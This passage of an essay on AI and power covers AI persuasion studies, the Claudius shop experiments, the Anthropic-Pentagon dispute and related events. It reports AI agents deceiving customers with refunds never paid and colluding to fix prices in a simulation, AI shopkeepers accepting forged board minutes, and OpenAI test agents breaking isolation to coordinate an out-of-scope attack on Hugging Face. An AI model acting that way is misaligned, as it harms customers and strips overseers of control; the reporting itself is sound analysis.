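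The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and gave volunteers a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21 pence.

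Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was still detectable.

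A temporary shift of 13 points could still decide a close election if it came in the last week. But the volunteers were taking part in a paid survey, and most voters would not give a stranger 14 minutes. The results also do little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Persuading a general to join a coup would be much harder, and he would probably want to meet whoever was asking.

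Rival campaigns can also use AI against each other, and the companies that supply it may then gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. This power is close to what Lukes meant by control of the agenda, and the companies would have it even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

### Running a shop

AI systems have been less impressive at managing money themselves. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost about a fifth of its $1,000 in roughly a month. Later that year, with newer models and a second AI supervising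 it, the business mostly stopped losing money.

The *Wall Street Journal* then tried the system in its newsroom. A reporter forged board minutes suspending the AI boss's authority, and both AI systems eventually accepted them as genuine. Claudius gave away nearly all of its stock, including a PlayStation, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

This was a very small coup, and it succeeded because the AI systems acting as officials were too trusting. A dictator who replaced civil servants with systems like these would not need to worry about their ambition, but anyone who could forge his orders might take over his government.

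Simulations allow longer trials. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 in a simulated year of running a vending machine business. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Claude also promised customers refunds it never paid, and when it competed with other AIs, it arranged with them to fix prices.

Trading is the most obvious way for an AI to get rich without needing customers. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. In less than three weeks, four lost about 30 per cent or more, and the best made about 22 per cent. The contest was too short to show whether these results came from skill or luck.

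These models are older than the ones that beat Zero Energy, and newer ones would probably make fewer silly mistakes. But a snack shop can earn only so much, however well a model runs it. So far, the companies that own AI have made far more by selling its work to other businesses than by using it to run businesses of their own.

### What the owners have earned

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That quarter's revenue was about 58 times what the invulnerable man could earn in a year by turning a generator sixteen hours a day.

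Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so its plans depend on further sales growth and continued support from investors and lenders.

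OpenAI's position is similar, although its figures are less recent. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had earned $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and used up about $8 billion in cash. It had also told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Anthropic's quarterly figures imply that its own rate was then between $46 billion and $68 billion, which would leave roughly $30 billion to $55 billion for OpenAI.

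These are very large sums for young companies, and their founders and early investors have become very rich on paper. But customers pay because the models are useful, and they can leave if another company offers a better one. The power the companies have gained comes from exchange and gives them no authority over their customers.

Rivals also follow closely. Mythos was the first model to complete one of AISI's long simulated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By November OpenAI's models were better at hacking than any AISI had previously tested, although the institute had not yet tested other companies' latest models on Zero Energy. The same month, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. None of these companies has turned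 a lead of a few months into anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

### How governments responded

A company with a dangerous model can limit who gets it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos, its best model, only to a limited group that included security researchers. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, although it limited the model's sales, at least at first. Mythos also gave officials a reason to work with Anthropic, and by August the US government was discussing using the model in several sensitive areas.

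Those discussions were surprising because the same government was trying to blacklist the company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this happened, mostly from undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

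That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over how it used the technology.

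On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and stop the department's partners from working with it. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

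Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

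As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court, Hegseth had used two different laws, so the company had to fight two cases. It won the first on 27 August, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the blacklisting and had told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

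Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during an important military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

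The dispute constrained Anthropic and pushed it away from the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Losing the $200 million agreement itself mattered much less, because by the third quarter the company was taking in that much about every 26 hours. Each side could manage without the other because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. Anthropic could also turn to courts that were willing to rule against a president, which Khodorkovsky could not do in Russia.

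The court order also shows how little control a developer may have over a model it has handed over. Anthropic's restrictions for the Pentagon existed only in a contract. The company could not see directly how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the rules. Once the model was running on military systems, the Pentagon controlled it for most practical purposes. By refusing to sign a new contract, Anthropic withdrew its cooperation, as a general does by resigning, but this could do little to stop a government that could buy a similar model elsewhere.

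The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, put milder pressure on the companies. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models. So far the investigation has mainly made the companies answer questions, and neither has gained anything from it.

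The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought the companies closer to the government. They signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

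The Accord may constrain the companies a little, but only with their consent. The Accord could also help them if customers and officials treat an audit as proof that a model is safe. Companies that help write the standards might make them expensive for smaller rivals to meet, though there is no evidence yet that any have. Whether the audits will look for the secret loyalties that worry Davidson and his co-authors depends on standards the companies have not yet had to meet.

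### Copies that did not serve their owner

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. The agents mostly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation organisation METR.

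OpenAI owned the models and the computers, but for several days hundreds of agents worked together on something the company didn't want. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Owning the agents therefore didn't guarantee their loyalty. But they weren't trying to rule anything, and the activity died down after many of their runs ended. Some details may be wrong because the investigators had to rely on other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence.

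The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the agents' attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The suit has not yet cost OpenAI much or changed what it can sell, but it could do both. A company that gains from its agents' work can evidently also be held responsible for their crimes, which gives it an incentive to control them that no dictator would have.

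### More capable systems

All of this happened while governments could still do without any one company's AI. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he could buy from its competitors. If one company's model had been five years ahead of the rest, he might have been more eager to compromise, or tried to take the company over. The companies also needed engineers, chipmakers, banks and customers, any of whom could refuse to work with them. We therefore can't judge from their record how much power an owner would have if AI could do most of those people's jobs.

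We also can't safely assume that progress will be gradual enough to give a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that it finished. Someone who had tested only the older model might have concluded that the network was secure. Likewise, an AI's failure to run a vending machine this year may be weak evidence about whether a later AI could run a ministry.
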